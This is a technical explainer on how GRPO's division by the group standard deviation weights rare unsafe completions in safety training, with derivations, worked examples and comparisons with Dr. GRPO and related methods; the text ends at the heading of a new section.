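# Standard-Deviation Scaling in GRPO and Rare Unsafe Completions in Safety Training

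## What is a group-relative advantage, and where does the standard deviation come in?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics, and other researchers have since used it to train models to refuse harmful requests. The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. It divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which affects how strongly each prompt influences training. When a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, the division puts a large weight on the rare sampled answer that complies. It is unclear whether that extra weight makes the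 model safer or mainly makes its training less stable.

### From a reward to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is sampled from those probabilities. The full output when the model stops, including any reasoning before the answer, is called a completion. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which maps each state to probabilities over actions.

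The reward is a single number for the finished completion. It carries no information about what the model should have written instead. All that training can do with it is make the completions it has sampled more or less probable, and it does this by adjusting the model's weights so that the log-probability of each completion (the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens) goes up or down. The advantage sets the direction and the strength. In the simplified form that Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, give, training maximizes the average of

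A × log π(completion | prompt),

where π is the model's probability and A the advantage, minus a penalty term described below. A completion with an advantage of +2 pulls its own log-probability up twice as hard as one with +1, and an advantage of −2 pushes down with the same force.

Using the raw reward as the advantage makes the updates noisy. Suppose that every completion to some prompt earns a reward of 1. Raw rewards would then push up the probability of every sampled completion, although none is better than the rest. Over very many samples these pushes cancel, because probabilities must sum to one, but over a handful they cancel only roughly, which leaves noise. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would ordinarily get on that prompt, so that a completion changes the weights only if its reward differs from the baseline.

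Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, takes its baseline from a value model, another network trained to predict the eventual reward from each point in a completion. Shao and colleagues objected that the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of memory and computation. They also noted that because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train a value model that is accurate at every earlier token.

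GRPO does without the value model. It samples a group of G completions to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. This is a reasonable substitute because the mean directly estimates the reward the model can expect on that prompt. Sampling takes more compute, though, and the *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 completions for each question. Shao and colleagues add that the reward models of the time learned from comparisons between answers to the same question, so relative scores suit them better than absolute ones.

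### The formula

Write r₁, …, r_G for the rewards of the G completions in a group and σ for their standard deviation. The advantage of completion i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (σ + δ).

The formula in *DeepSeekMath* omits the small constant δ, but Rong and colleagues include it, as software generally must, to avoid division by zero. It matters only in a unanimous group, one whose completions all receive the same reward. There σ and every numerator are zero, so with δ in the denominator every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt at that step about which completions to prefer.

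When the reward covers the whole completion, as it does in the safety recipes below, every token in the completion receives the same advantage. If an answer opens with three harmless sentences and turns dangerous in the fourth, the update lowers the probability of all four.

Subtracting the group mean (mean-centring) determines which completions training favours. Dividing by σ then rescales all the advantages in the group by the same factor, without changing their signs or ranking. Shao and colleagues argue for the group mean in some detail but present the division simply as a normalization of the rewards. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the open-source training library TRL, gives more of a rationale. The division gives the advantages in each group unit variance, and without it the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the reward and on which prompts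 are in the batch. The documentation also warns that the division introduces a difficulty bias. Liu and colleagues identified this bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes it by omitting the division.

Two more parts of the algorithm affect how far an advantage can move the model. Ratio clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, away from its value when the model sampled the completion. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

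### Rewards in safety training

In mathematics, the reward can come from checking the final answer against a known solution. Safety training has no such solution, so a judge scores each completion. The judge can be a classifier, another language model or a fixed rule. The training set normally mixes harmful and benign prompts. In the simplest setup, the judge scores a response to a harmful prompt 1 if it is safe, typically a refusal, and 0 if it is unsafe. On a benign prompt, the reward depends on whether the completion helps. Without benign prompts, a model could get the maximum reward by refusing everything, and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, would not be penalized.

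Published recipes are rather different in their details. Rong and colleagues train models that read images as well as text. They sample eight completions per prompt and use the normalized advantage given above. They score completions with a set of rules. Up to half of the reward is for correctly labelling the request as safe or unsafe, and the other half is for refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. A completion in the wrong format gets zero. The rules detect refusals by searching for keywords such as "sorry" and "cannot".

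*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also normalizes rewards within the group, but uses only four completions per prompt and a graded reward. An automatic moderation service scores each answer's risk in several categories of harm, and the reward is 1 minus the highest score. The reward depends only on the final answer, but the resulting update also applies to the model's reasoning. The default reward ignores helpfulness, while a variant subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a prompt that a safety judge labels safe.

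*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a third arrangement in the GRPO baseline it compares with its own method. The baseline uses both harmful and benign prompts, and its reward is the sum of a format reward of 0 or 1 and a safety reward between 0 and 1 derived from a safety guard (a classifier that flags unsafe output).

The plain 0-or-1 reward simplifies the rewards these groups use. It makes the effect of dividing by the standard deviation easy to see, and most of the questions about rare unsafe completions already arise with it.

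### Seven refusals and one unsafe answer

Suppose a group contains eight completions for one harmful prompt. The judge labels seven as refusals, which each get a reward of 1, and one as compliant, which gets 0.

The mean reward is 7/8, or 0.875. Mean-centring gives each refusal 1 − 0.875 = +0.125 and the unsafe answer 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. To find the standard deviation, square these eight numbers and average them. The seven refusals contribute 0.0156 each and the unsafe answer contributes 0.7656, for a total of 0.875; an eighth of this is 0.109, and its square root is 0.331. Dividing by σ = 0.331 gives the advantages:

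- unsafe answer: −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65
- each refusal: +0.125 / 0.331 = +0.38

The seven positive advantages add up to +2.65, which exactly offsets the negative one, because differences from the mean sum to zero in any group. The upward push is spread over seven completions, while the whole downward push falls on one. Dividing by the standard deviation has roughly tripled every number in the group, so the unsafe answer enters the update with a coefficient of −2.65 instead of the −0.875 it would get from mean-centring alone.

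### What the software actually divides by

The figure of −2.65 depends on which standard deviation is used, which the "std" in the formula doesn't specify. The calculation above uses the population standard deviation, which averages the squared distances over all G completions, as Rong and colleagues also write it. The sample standard deviation divides by G − 1 instead. For the same eight rewards it equals 0.354, so the unsafe answer gets −2.47 and each refusal gets +0.35. AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, the documentation of another open-source library, lists the sample version (under the name "unbiased") as its default, with δ set to 0.00001, which is too small to visibly change the example.

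Libraries also let the user change or remove the divisor. In TRL, the option is `scale_rewards`. According to Hugging Face, it defaults to `"group"`, which divides by the standard deviation within each group. `"batch"` keeps the group mean but uses the standard deviation over all completions in the batch, and `"none"` or `False` turns scaling off. In verl, which Rong and colleagues used to train their models, the corresponding option is `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists setting it to `False` among the changes that turn GRPO into Dr. GRPO, which implies that it is on in an ordinary GRPO run.

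The table below shows the result of each choice for the seven refusals and one unsafe answer. The batch row assumes that half of all rewards in the batch are 1 and half are 0.

| Divisor | Its value | Unsafe answer | Each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, population standard deviation | 0.331 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Group, sample standard deviation | 0.354 | −2.47 | +0.35 |
| Batch standard deviation | 0.5 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
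| No division | – | −0.875 | +0.125 |

The difference between the two group versions is small and would rarely matter in practice, but whether a run divides by the group's standard deviation at all makes a difference of a factor of about three here. The algorithm's name doesn't always show which divisor a run used. For example, a configuration table that inclusionAI publishes for AReaL lists GRPO with both the mean and the standard deviation of its advantage normalization set to `batch`. Anyone comparing safety results across papers would do well to check the setting itself.

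TRL also samples eight completions per prompt by default, as in the example. It sets the KL coefficient to zero, where *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and makes a single pass over each batch of completions. Hugging Face notes that with a single pass, the clipped objective reduces to the unclipped one. With these settings, neither the KL penalty nor ratio clipping reduces the effect of the −2.65 advantage.

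## What is the difficulty bias, and what does Dr. GRPO change?

The criticism of the standard-deviation division comes from research on mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues investigated why models trained with GRPO write longer and longer answers, and found two divisions in the formula that they thought should not be there. One divides each completion's contribution to the update by its length in tokens. The other is the division by σ, which they blame for a "question-level difficulty bias".

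Liu and colleagues argue that when a question is far too easy or far too hard for the model, nearly all of its completions get the same reward, so the standard deviation σ is small. Dividing by a small σ makes the advantages large, which gives the question more weight in the update than a question of medium difficulty. They acknowledge that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but the usual method uses one divisor for the whole batch, which rescales every prompt equally. GRPO computes a separate divisor for each prompt, so a prompt's weight depends on how much the rewards vary across its sampled completions.

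Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") drops both divisions. It keeps the group mean as the baseline and replaces the completion's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. Because GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ in two ways, attributing a difference in their results to σ requires another run that removes only one of the divisions. The main benefit that Liu and colleagues report is shorter wrong answers, which would be expected from removing the length division, so it is little evidence about σ. The rest of this comparison concerns only σ.

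### The size of the update on one prompt

GRPO multiplies the advantage of each completion i, Aᵢ, by the gradient of that completion's log-probability, sᵢ. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights increases that completion's probability fastest. Ignoring ratio clipping and the KL penalty, the update on one prompt is the average of Aᵢsᵢ over the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this average reduces to a simple expression when rewards are 0 or 1.

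Suppose that k of the G completions receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation works out as

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Every rewarded completion has the same advantage, (1 − k/G)/σ, or (G − k)/(Gσ). Every unrewarded completion has the advantage −k/(Gσ). Now let s₊ be the average gradient over the k rewarded completions and s₋ the average over the G − k unrewarded ones. The rewarded gradients add up to k·s₊ and the unrewarded ones to (G − k)·s₋, so the average over the group is

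(1/G) × [k(G − k)/(Gσ) · s₊ − k(G − k)/(Gσ) · s₋] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s₊ − s₋).

But k(G − k)/G² is just σ². One σ cancels, which leaves

GRPO update = σ × (s₊ − s₋).

Without the division there is no σ in the denominator to cancel, and the update is

Dr. GRPO update = σ² × (s₊ − s₋).

For seven refusals and one unsafe answer, the factor is 0.331 with the division and 0.109 without it. Only the length of the step differs. A learning rate can compensate for any change that affects all prompts equally, so the division matters only because it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

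The identity holds for groups and models of any size, but only for the first update on a batch of completions and only for 0-or-1 rewards, not graded rewards like those of Kim and colleagues. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already written down both expressions in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had derived a version for the expected value of the objective, with p(1 − p) in place of σ². Bay and Yearick's contribution is to treat the finite group as the main object and work out its consequences.

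### More weight, yet a smaller step

GRPO gives more weight to prompts with a low σ, as Liu and colleagues say, even though the identity makes the update proportional to σ. A prompt with nearly unanimous completions therefore moves the model least. The numbers for a group of eight show how both statements are true.

| Split of rewards | Factor with division (σ) | Factor without division (σ²) | Ratio |
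|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.0 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 2.3 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 |
| 8 to 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Both factors shrink as the group becomes more lopsided, but σ² shrinks faster. A group that splits seven to one counts 66% as much as an evenly split group under GRPO and only 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. So GRPO gives nearly unanimous prompts extra weight relative to Dr. GRPO, but still takes its largest steps on the evenly split ones.

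This comparison assumes that s₊ − s₋ has about the same length for every prompt, which the identity does not guarantee. If a group contains only one unsafe answer, s₋ is the gradient of that answer and is not shortened by averaging with others. The actual update for such a group could well be longer than expected from its factor.

In a group with one unsafe answer and seven refusals, the unsafe answer has an advantage of −2.65, while in an evenly split group every advantage is +1 or −1. But the average size of the eight advantages, ignoring their signs, is 0.66 in the lopsided group and 1 in the even one. Published explanations often get only half of this right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook, describes the formula as one that "shouts loudest" about prompts that are almost decided, because these have larger advantages, which is true of the odd one out but not of the group as a whole.

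Li and colleagues also describe a difficulty bias, but they mean that GRPO gives *too little* weight to very easy and very hard questions, since √(p(1 − p)) falls to zero at both extremes. They argue that if a model solves a question once in ten attempts, training should make the most of that success, and that if it fails once in ten, it still has something to learn. *MCPO* (2026) agrees and calls the pattern a severe misallocation of weight. The two groups disagree because Liu and colleagues compare GRPO's weights with those of plain mean-centring, whereas Li and colleagues compare them with an equal weight for every prompt.

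Dr. GRPO increases the imbalance in how much questions count. A question the model answers correctly 10% of the time counts 60% as much as one it answers correctly half the time under GRPO, but only 36% as much under Dr. GRPO. Li and colleagues write that Dr. GRPO mitigates the imbalance, but by their own standard they should have preferred GRPO. They propose removing the weighting factor altogether. In a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the version without the factor more quickly raised the share of questions the model always got right and lowered the share it always got wrong.

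### The objective behind each update

The factor for one group is not enough to determine what training maximizes in the long run. Let p be the probability that a completion earns a reward of 1, which on a harmful prompt is the safe rate. As the group size G grows, the fraction k/G approaches p, and σ approaches √(p(1 − p)).

The average gradients settle too. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so averaging over the rewarded completions gives ∇p/p, where ∇p is the gradient of p itself. Over the unrewarded completions the average is −∇p/(1 − p), because whatever makes those more likely must lower p. The difference s₊ − s₋ is therefore ∇p/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying it by the two factors gives

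- GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) × ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = ∇p/√(p(1 − p))
- Dr. GRPO: p(1 − p) × ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = ∇p

The first line is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p, and the second is the gradient of the success rate p. With large groups, GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of 2·arcsin√p over the training prompts, while Dr. GRPO does so on the average of p.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues reached the arcsine result while studying how to train models that get several attempts at a problem. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found it independently at about the same time. Statisticians have long used the arcsine of the square root to make the variance of a sample proportion roughly the same at every true rate. Without it, the variance is larger when the true rate is near one half than when it is near 0 or 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave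 open whether this effect on variance has anything to do with stable training.

The slope of each objective with respect to the success rate p measures how much a small improvement counts. For Dr. GRPO, the slope is 1 at every success rate. For GRPO, it is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and about 10 at p = 0.99. Raising a model's safe rate on a prompt from 98% to 99% adds 0.083 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.020. Either improvement adds 0.01 to Dr. GRPO's objective. GRPO's uneven weighting is the exact form of Liu and colleagues' difficulty bias. It is symmetric, so prompts that the model nearly always fails get the same extra weight as prompts that it nearly always passes.

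It also settles the apparent contradiction in another way. The weight on an improvement is greatest when p is near 0 or 1, but p is harder to move there. In the simplest model, a single number controls p through a logistic curve, and the slope of p is p(1 − p). Multiplying this slope by the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) gives √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 1/2.

There are other possible objectives besides these two. Davis and Recht show that a family of advantage formulas amounts to gradient ascent on some increasing function of p, and that dividing by the variance σ² instead of the standard deviation makes that function close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing by the variance leaves a factor of 1 on every mixed group, so it is in effect what Li and colleagues recommend. The three options compare as follows.

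| Divisor | Factor on s₊ − s₋ | Objective with large groups | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | σ² | p | 1 | 1 |
| σ (GRPO) | σ | 2·arcsin√p | 2 | 10 |
| σ² | 1 | log(p/(1 − p)) | 4 | 101 |

Davis and Recht also derive the exact objective for finite groups, including the small constant δ that software adds to σ. As δ grows, the objective moves from the arcsine towards p, because a large constant makes the differences in σ between groups negligible. In practice δ is too small for this to matter.

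They see no reason to prefer any other increasing function of p to p itself. On a single prompt, maximizing any increasing function of p is the same problem as maximizing p. On many prompts, a model flexible enough to succeed on all of them has the same optimum under every such function, with p = 1 on each prompt. They compare the dispute to one over which of two standard loss functions is better for classification. They concede that the choice may affect the path of training, and that its effects with several prompts are hard to predict.

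That concession matters more than they suggest. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, and all prompts share the same weights, so improving the model on one prompt can make it worse on another. This conflict is inherent in safety training, since training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. When training doesn't reach the optimum, the slope of the objective influences which prompts improve first and which are sacrificed.

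In an earlier analysis, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) includes refusals among the behaviours that a simple 0-or-1 reward can enforce. He finds that, with large groups, GRPO raises the probability of rewarded completions with a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and lowers that of unrewarded ones with a weight of √(p/(1 − p)). At p = 7/8, these weights are 0.38 and 2.65, as in the example of the seven refusals. He concludes that once a model mostly succeeds, GRPO penalizes failures more than it reinforces successes. This is correct for individual completions, but the imbalance comes from mean-centring, not from dividing by the standard deviation. Mean-centring alone gives weights of 1 − p and p, which have the same ratio.

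### What "unbiased" means

Liu and colleagues describe Dr. GRPO as statistically unbiased. Its update, averaged over all the groups the model might sample, points along the gradient of the expected reward, which is ∇p for 0-or-1 rewards. Subtracting a baseline preserves this property as long as the baseline for a completion does not depend on that completion. The group mean seems to violate this condition because it includes each completion's own reward.

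A line of algebra removes the worry. Let bᵢ be the mean reward of the other G − 1 completions in the group. This is the leave-one-out baseline, which an algorithm called RLOO uses, and it plainly does not depend on completion i. Then

rᵢ − mean = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − bᵢ).

Suppose one of eight completions is an unsafe answer with reward 0 and the other seven are refusals with reward 1. The unsafe answer's leave-one-out advantage is −1, and its mean-centred advantage is 7/8 of that, or −0.875. Mean-centring is harmless because the same factor of 7/8 applies to every completion of every prompt, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

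The learning rate cannot absorb σ in the same way, because σ varies from group to group. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that dividing by σ makes the update a biased estimate of ∇p. But by Davis and Recht's finite-group result, the average GRPO update is the exact gradient of a different increasing function of p, so the update is an unbiased estimate of that function's gradient. Whether the division is a mistake therefore depends on what the trainer wants to maximize. Liu and colleagues assume that it is the average success rate, which is natural in mathematics, where benchmarks report average accuracy. That assumption is less obviously right for someone whose main concern is the last few failures of a model that nearly always refuses.

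*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) uses "bias" in yet another sense. It considers only mixed groups, since unanimous ones produce no update. If a model's success rate on a prompt is 0.99, a mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at most 0.875, so the baseline is always too low. When the success rate is near zero, the baseline is always too high. According to the paper, dividing by σ rescales this error but does not remove it. This does not conflict with Liu and colleagues, who average over all groups, so that the zero updates from unanimous groups exactly offset the inflated ones from mixed groups.

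### How much weight the division moves

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, the dataset records how many of 64 attempts Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, got right. They used the fraction of correct attempts as p and calculated how much of the total gradient would come from problems of each difficulty, assuming that s₊ − s₋ has the same length for every problem.

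With large groups on this corpus, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 13.9% of the gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. The division also lowers the share for problems solved between 40% and 60% of the time, from 22.8% under Dr. GRPO to 17.5% under GRPO.

The effect is considerably smaller with groups of eight, a common size. Bay and Yearick measured 14.3% for Dr. GRPO and 17.0% for GRPO at this size, a gap of less than three percentage points, compared with almost eleven in the large-group limit. The gap shrinks because small groups on extreme prompts are so often unanimous. With groups of eight, 44% of groups on Big-Math give no update, and a prompt with a success rate of 5% or 95% produces on average only about half of its large-group gradient under GRPO. Dr. GRPO's share barely changes because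 the average of σ² is p(1 − p) times (G − 1)/G at any group size, and the factor (G − 1)/G scales all prompts equally. The large-group formulas therefore exaggerate the effect of the division on rare unsafe completions.

The figures for groups of eight come from a simulated training run, which also tested whether the extra weight makes a difference over time. Bay and Yearick ran the simulation for 150 steps on 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. By the end, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. A third method, DAPO, which replaces unanimous groups with fresh samples, was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

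The simulation did not use a language model or require finding correct answers in text. Each prompt had its own policy with a single parameter that set the probability of success, so training on one prompt could not help or hurt performance on another. Part of the gap may also come from GRPO's larger steps. Since σ is never more than one half, GRPO's step on a mixed group is at least twice as long as Dr. GRPO's, so at the same learning rate GRPO moves faster on every prompt. The hardest quarter of prompts also started with success rates near zero, whereas the prompts of interest in safety training have success rates near one. Bay and Yearick propose a full language-model run as the next test, with logs of how much gradient goes to each level of difficulty.

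*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports such measurements from a 7-billion-parameter model. Among the prompts that produced any update, the estimated values of σ differed by a factor of at most 1.5, and the schemes for normalizing advantages gave nearly the same results. A method that stopped drawing prompts whose estimated σ was zero gave noticeably different results. The narrow range is expected for small groups because σ in a mixed group of eight can only lie between 0.331 and 0.5, which is also a factor of 1.5. The large contrast in that run was between prompts that produced an update and prompts that didn't, and dividing by σ cannot change which prompts produce one.

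## How large is the advantage of one unsafe completion among refusals?

The claim that one unsafe completion has an outsized effect on training can mean that its advantage is large in itself, that its advantage is large compared with those of the refusals in its group, or that its group has too much weight relative to other groups. In a group of seven refusals and one unsafe completion, dividing by the standard deviation triples the unsafe completion's advantage, leaves its ratio to the refusals' advantages unchanged, and raises the group's weight by half relative to an evenly split group. The effect over a whole run also depends on how often such groups occur, and when unsafe completions are rare, most groups contain none.

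### The advantage itself

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derive a closed formula for the advantage when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of the G completions earn a reward of 1, each of those has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each of the others has −√(k/(G − k)). When one unsafe completion earns 0 and every refusal earns 1, k = G − 1, so the unsafe completion gets −√(G − 1) and each refusal gets 1/√(G − 1). Mean-centring alone would give −(G − 1)/G and 1/G. The entries below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from published results.

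| Group size G | Unsafe, with division | Each refusal, with division | Unsafe, without division | Each refusal, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| 16 | −3.87 | +0.26 | −0.94 | +0.06 |
| 64 | −7.94 | +0.13 | −0.98 | +0.02 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the unsafe completion's advantage keep growing in magnitude as groups get larger, whereas the undivided advantage never goes beyond −1. The divided values here use the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation gives −(G − 1)/√G instead, which differs by less than 1% at G = 64.

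A larger advantage does not always produce a larger update, because GRPO averages over the group. On one prompt, the unsafe completion's gradient has a coefficient of −2.65/8 = −0.33 at G = 8 but only −7.94/64 = −0.12 at G = 64. Larger groups therefore reduce the unsafe completion's weight if the trainer keeps the number of prompts per batch fixed. If the trainer instead keeps the number of completions fixed and uses fewer prompts, the coefficient grows in proportion to the advantage.

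Even with graded rewards, no completion can have an advantage larger in magnitude than √(G − 1), because none of G numbers can lie more than √(G − 1) population standard deviations from their mean. A number reaches that distance only when all the others are equal, as when one unsafe answer appears among identically scored refusals. A second unsafe answer in a group of eight changes the advantage of each from −2.65 to −1.73. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the change is only from −0.875 to −0.75.

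### The ratio to the refusals

In a group of eight, the unsafe completion's advantage is seven times the size of each refusal's. The ratio is 15 to 1 in a group of 16 and 63 to 1 in a group of 64. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change these ratios, because it scales every advantage in the group by the same factor.

Mean-centring causes the imbalance. It makes a group's advantages sum to zero, so the advantage of a single unsafe completion is as large in magnitude as those of all the refusals combined, however many there are.

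Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, work out what this does to the model's probabilities in a simplified setting, where every possible completion has its own adjustable score, or logit. One update changes a completion's logit by the learning rate times

A − C × π,

where A is the completion's advantage (zero if the model did not sample it), C the sum of all advantages in the group, and π the completion's probability. Since C is zero, each sampled completion's logit changes in proportion to its own advantage, and the logits of unsampled completions stay where they are. With a learning rate of η, the unsafe answer's logit falls by 2.65η with the division and by 0.875η without it. Neither version directly touches the other unsafe answers that the model could have written.

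In a real model all completions share the same weights, so lowering the probability of one unsafe answer will usually lower the probability of similar ones too. The simplified setting still separates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation from the effect of subtracting the mean, which are easy to confuse. Removing the division shrinks the unsafe answer's penalty and the refusals' positive advantages by the same proportion. A trainer who thinks one unsafe answer should not count as much as seven refusals has to change the mean-centring, or rescale positive and negative advantages separately.

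### The weight of the whole group

Dividing by σ changes the size of advantages in one group relative to another, which a change in learning rate cannot offset. The division multiplies all advantages by 2 in an evenly split group and by G/√(G − 1) in a group with one unsafe completion, which is 3.02 at G = 8. The relative gain is therefore G/(2√(G − 1)). *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that make recommendations, derives this expression as the largest relative gain that the division can give one mixed group over another, and gives 1.51 for groups of eight. The rest of the table follows by arithmetic. Its last two columns compare the factors σ and σ² that multiply the update on each group.

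| Group size G | One-unsafe group multiplied by | Relative gain over an even split | Weight against an even split, with division | Same, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.02 | 1.5 | 66% | 44% |
| 16 | 4.13 | 2.1 | 48% | 23% |
| 64 | 8.06 | 4.0 | 25% | 6% |

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the group's weight by a larger factor in larger groups, because one unsafe answer in 64 is a more lopsided result than one in eight. The weight still falls as group size grows, with or without the division.

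The percentages depend on how one measures a group's weight. Yu and colleagues sum the absolute values of the advantages and get 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of rewarded completions in the group. At G = 8, this again gives a group with one unsafe completion 66% of the weight of an evenly split group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* sums the squares of the advantages instead, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives every mixed group the same total.

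Each measure is right under a different assumption about the gradients. If all refusals push the model's weights in one direction and unsafe answers push them in another, the sum of absolute advantages tracks the size of the update. If every completion pushes in an unrelated direction, the square root of the sum of squares tracks it instead. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so the first assumption is probably closer to the truth for them. At G = 8, dividing by the standard deviation raises a one-unsafe group's sum of squares by a factor of 2.3 relative to an even split. The square root and the sum of absolute advantages each rise by a factor of 1.5. A one-unsafe group doesn't outweigh an evenly split one on either measure, and could do so only if the unsafe completion's gradient were unusually large.

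### How often a group contains exactly one unsafe completion

If the model produces an unsafe completion to a prompt with probability q, and the G samples are independent, the chance of exactly one unsafe completion in the group is

G × q × (1 − q)^(G − 1).

In groups of eight, exactly one completion is unsafe in 7.5% of groups at q = 1% and 28% at q = 5%. The table shows these shares, calculated from the formula above. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change them. *Where Groups Split* (2026) proves that the probability of a unanimous group is p^G + (1 − p)^G and that its advantages are zero under any finite rescaling.

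| Unsafe rate q | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 13.8% | 34.0% |
| 5% | 27.9% | 37.1% | 12.6% |

The last entry is low because a group of 64 contains 3.2 unsafe completions on average at q = 5%, so having exactly one is unusual.

In a hypothetical batch of 256 harmful prompts, each with eight completions and a q = 1% chance that any completion is unsafe, about 236 groups contain only refusals and do not affect the model through their advantages. About 19 groups contain one unsafe completion, and on average fewer than one contains two or more. When unsafe output is this rare, the model therefore learns from harmful prompts mainly through groups of seven refusals and one unsafe completion.

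However, an average unsafe rate of 1% doesn't guarantee this pattern. The average is the same if the model responds unsafely half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A batch of 256 prompts would then include about five from that 2%. Their groups would nearly always contain both safe and unsafe completions, but a group with exactly one unsafe completion would appear in only about one batch in six. A trainer therefore needs unsafe rates for individual prompts to know how much dividing by the standard deviation matters.

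The extra weight from the division also doesn't offset the rarity of unsafe completions. Averaged over all groups of eight, including the unanimous ones, the factor σ is 0.026 for a prompt with q = 1% and 0.464 for a prompt with q = 50%. Over time, the safer prompt therefore counts about 5.6% as much as the other, compared with 4.0% without the division. These figures are also calculated, and they assume that the difference between the average safe and unsafe gradients has the same length on both prompts.

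### The weight on an improvement levels off

In the large-group limit, GRPO weights a small improvement in a prompt's safe rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is about 10 when the unsafe rate q = 1 − p is 1%, and it grows without bound as q approaches zero. A group of eight can't produce such weights, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation of eight 0-or-1 rewards is 0.331. A single unsafe completion in the group therefore gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the true unsafe rate is 1% or one in a million.

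The exact weight for any group size is the average of σ over all possible groups, divided by p(1 − p). Bay and Yearick write the average as a sum over the number of rewarded completions. At q = 1% and G = 8, groups with one unsafe completion contribute 0.0746 × 0.331 = 0.0247 to this sum, and groups with two or more add 0.0012. Dividing the total of 0.0258 by 0.99 × 0.01 gives a weight of 2.6.

As q falls further, nearly every mixed group has exactly one unsafe completion. The average of σ then approaches q√(G − 1), and the weight approaches √(G − 1), which is the size of the unsafe completion's advantage. The values below are calculated from the exact sum.

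| Unsafe rate q | G = 8 | G = 64 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 7.8 | 31.6 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.65 | 7.94 | No limit |

At a group size of G = 8, a one-point improvement counts only 1.4 times as much at an unsafe rate of 1% as at 50%, whereas the large-group formula gives a ratio of five. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the weight is (G − 1)/G at every unsafe rate, so the improvement counts equally at both. The difficulty bias towards nearly safe prompts is therefore mild in groups of eight, and a trainer who wants a strong bias needs larger groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a prompt with an unsafe rate of 5%, the average update reaches 90% of its large-group size with groups of 42 completions and 95% with groups of 69. They note that most trainers pick 8 or 16 by convention.

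They also offer an approximation, which multiplies the large-group value by 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)), and warn that it loses accuracy when p is near 0 or 1. It is unusable for rare unsafe completions. At q = 1% and G = 8, for example, it gives a negative number.

### Leaving out unanimous groups

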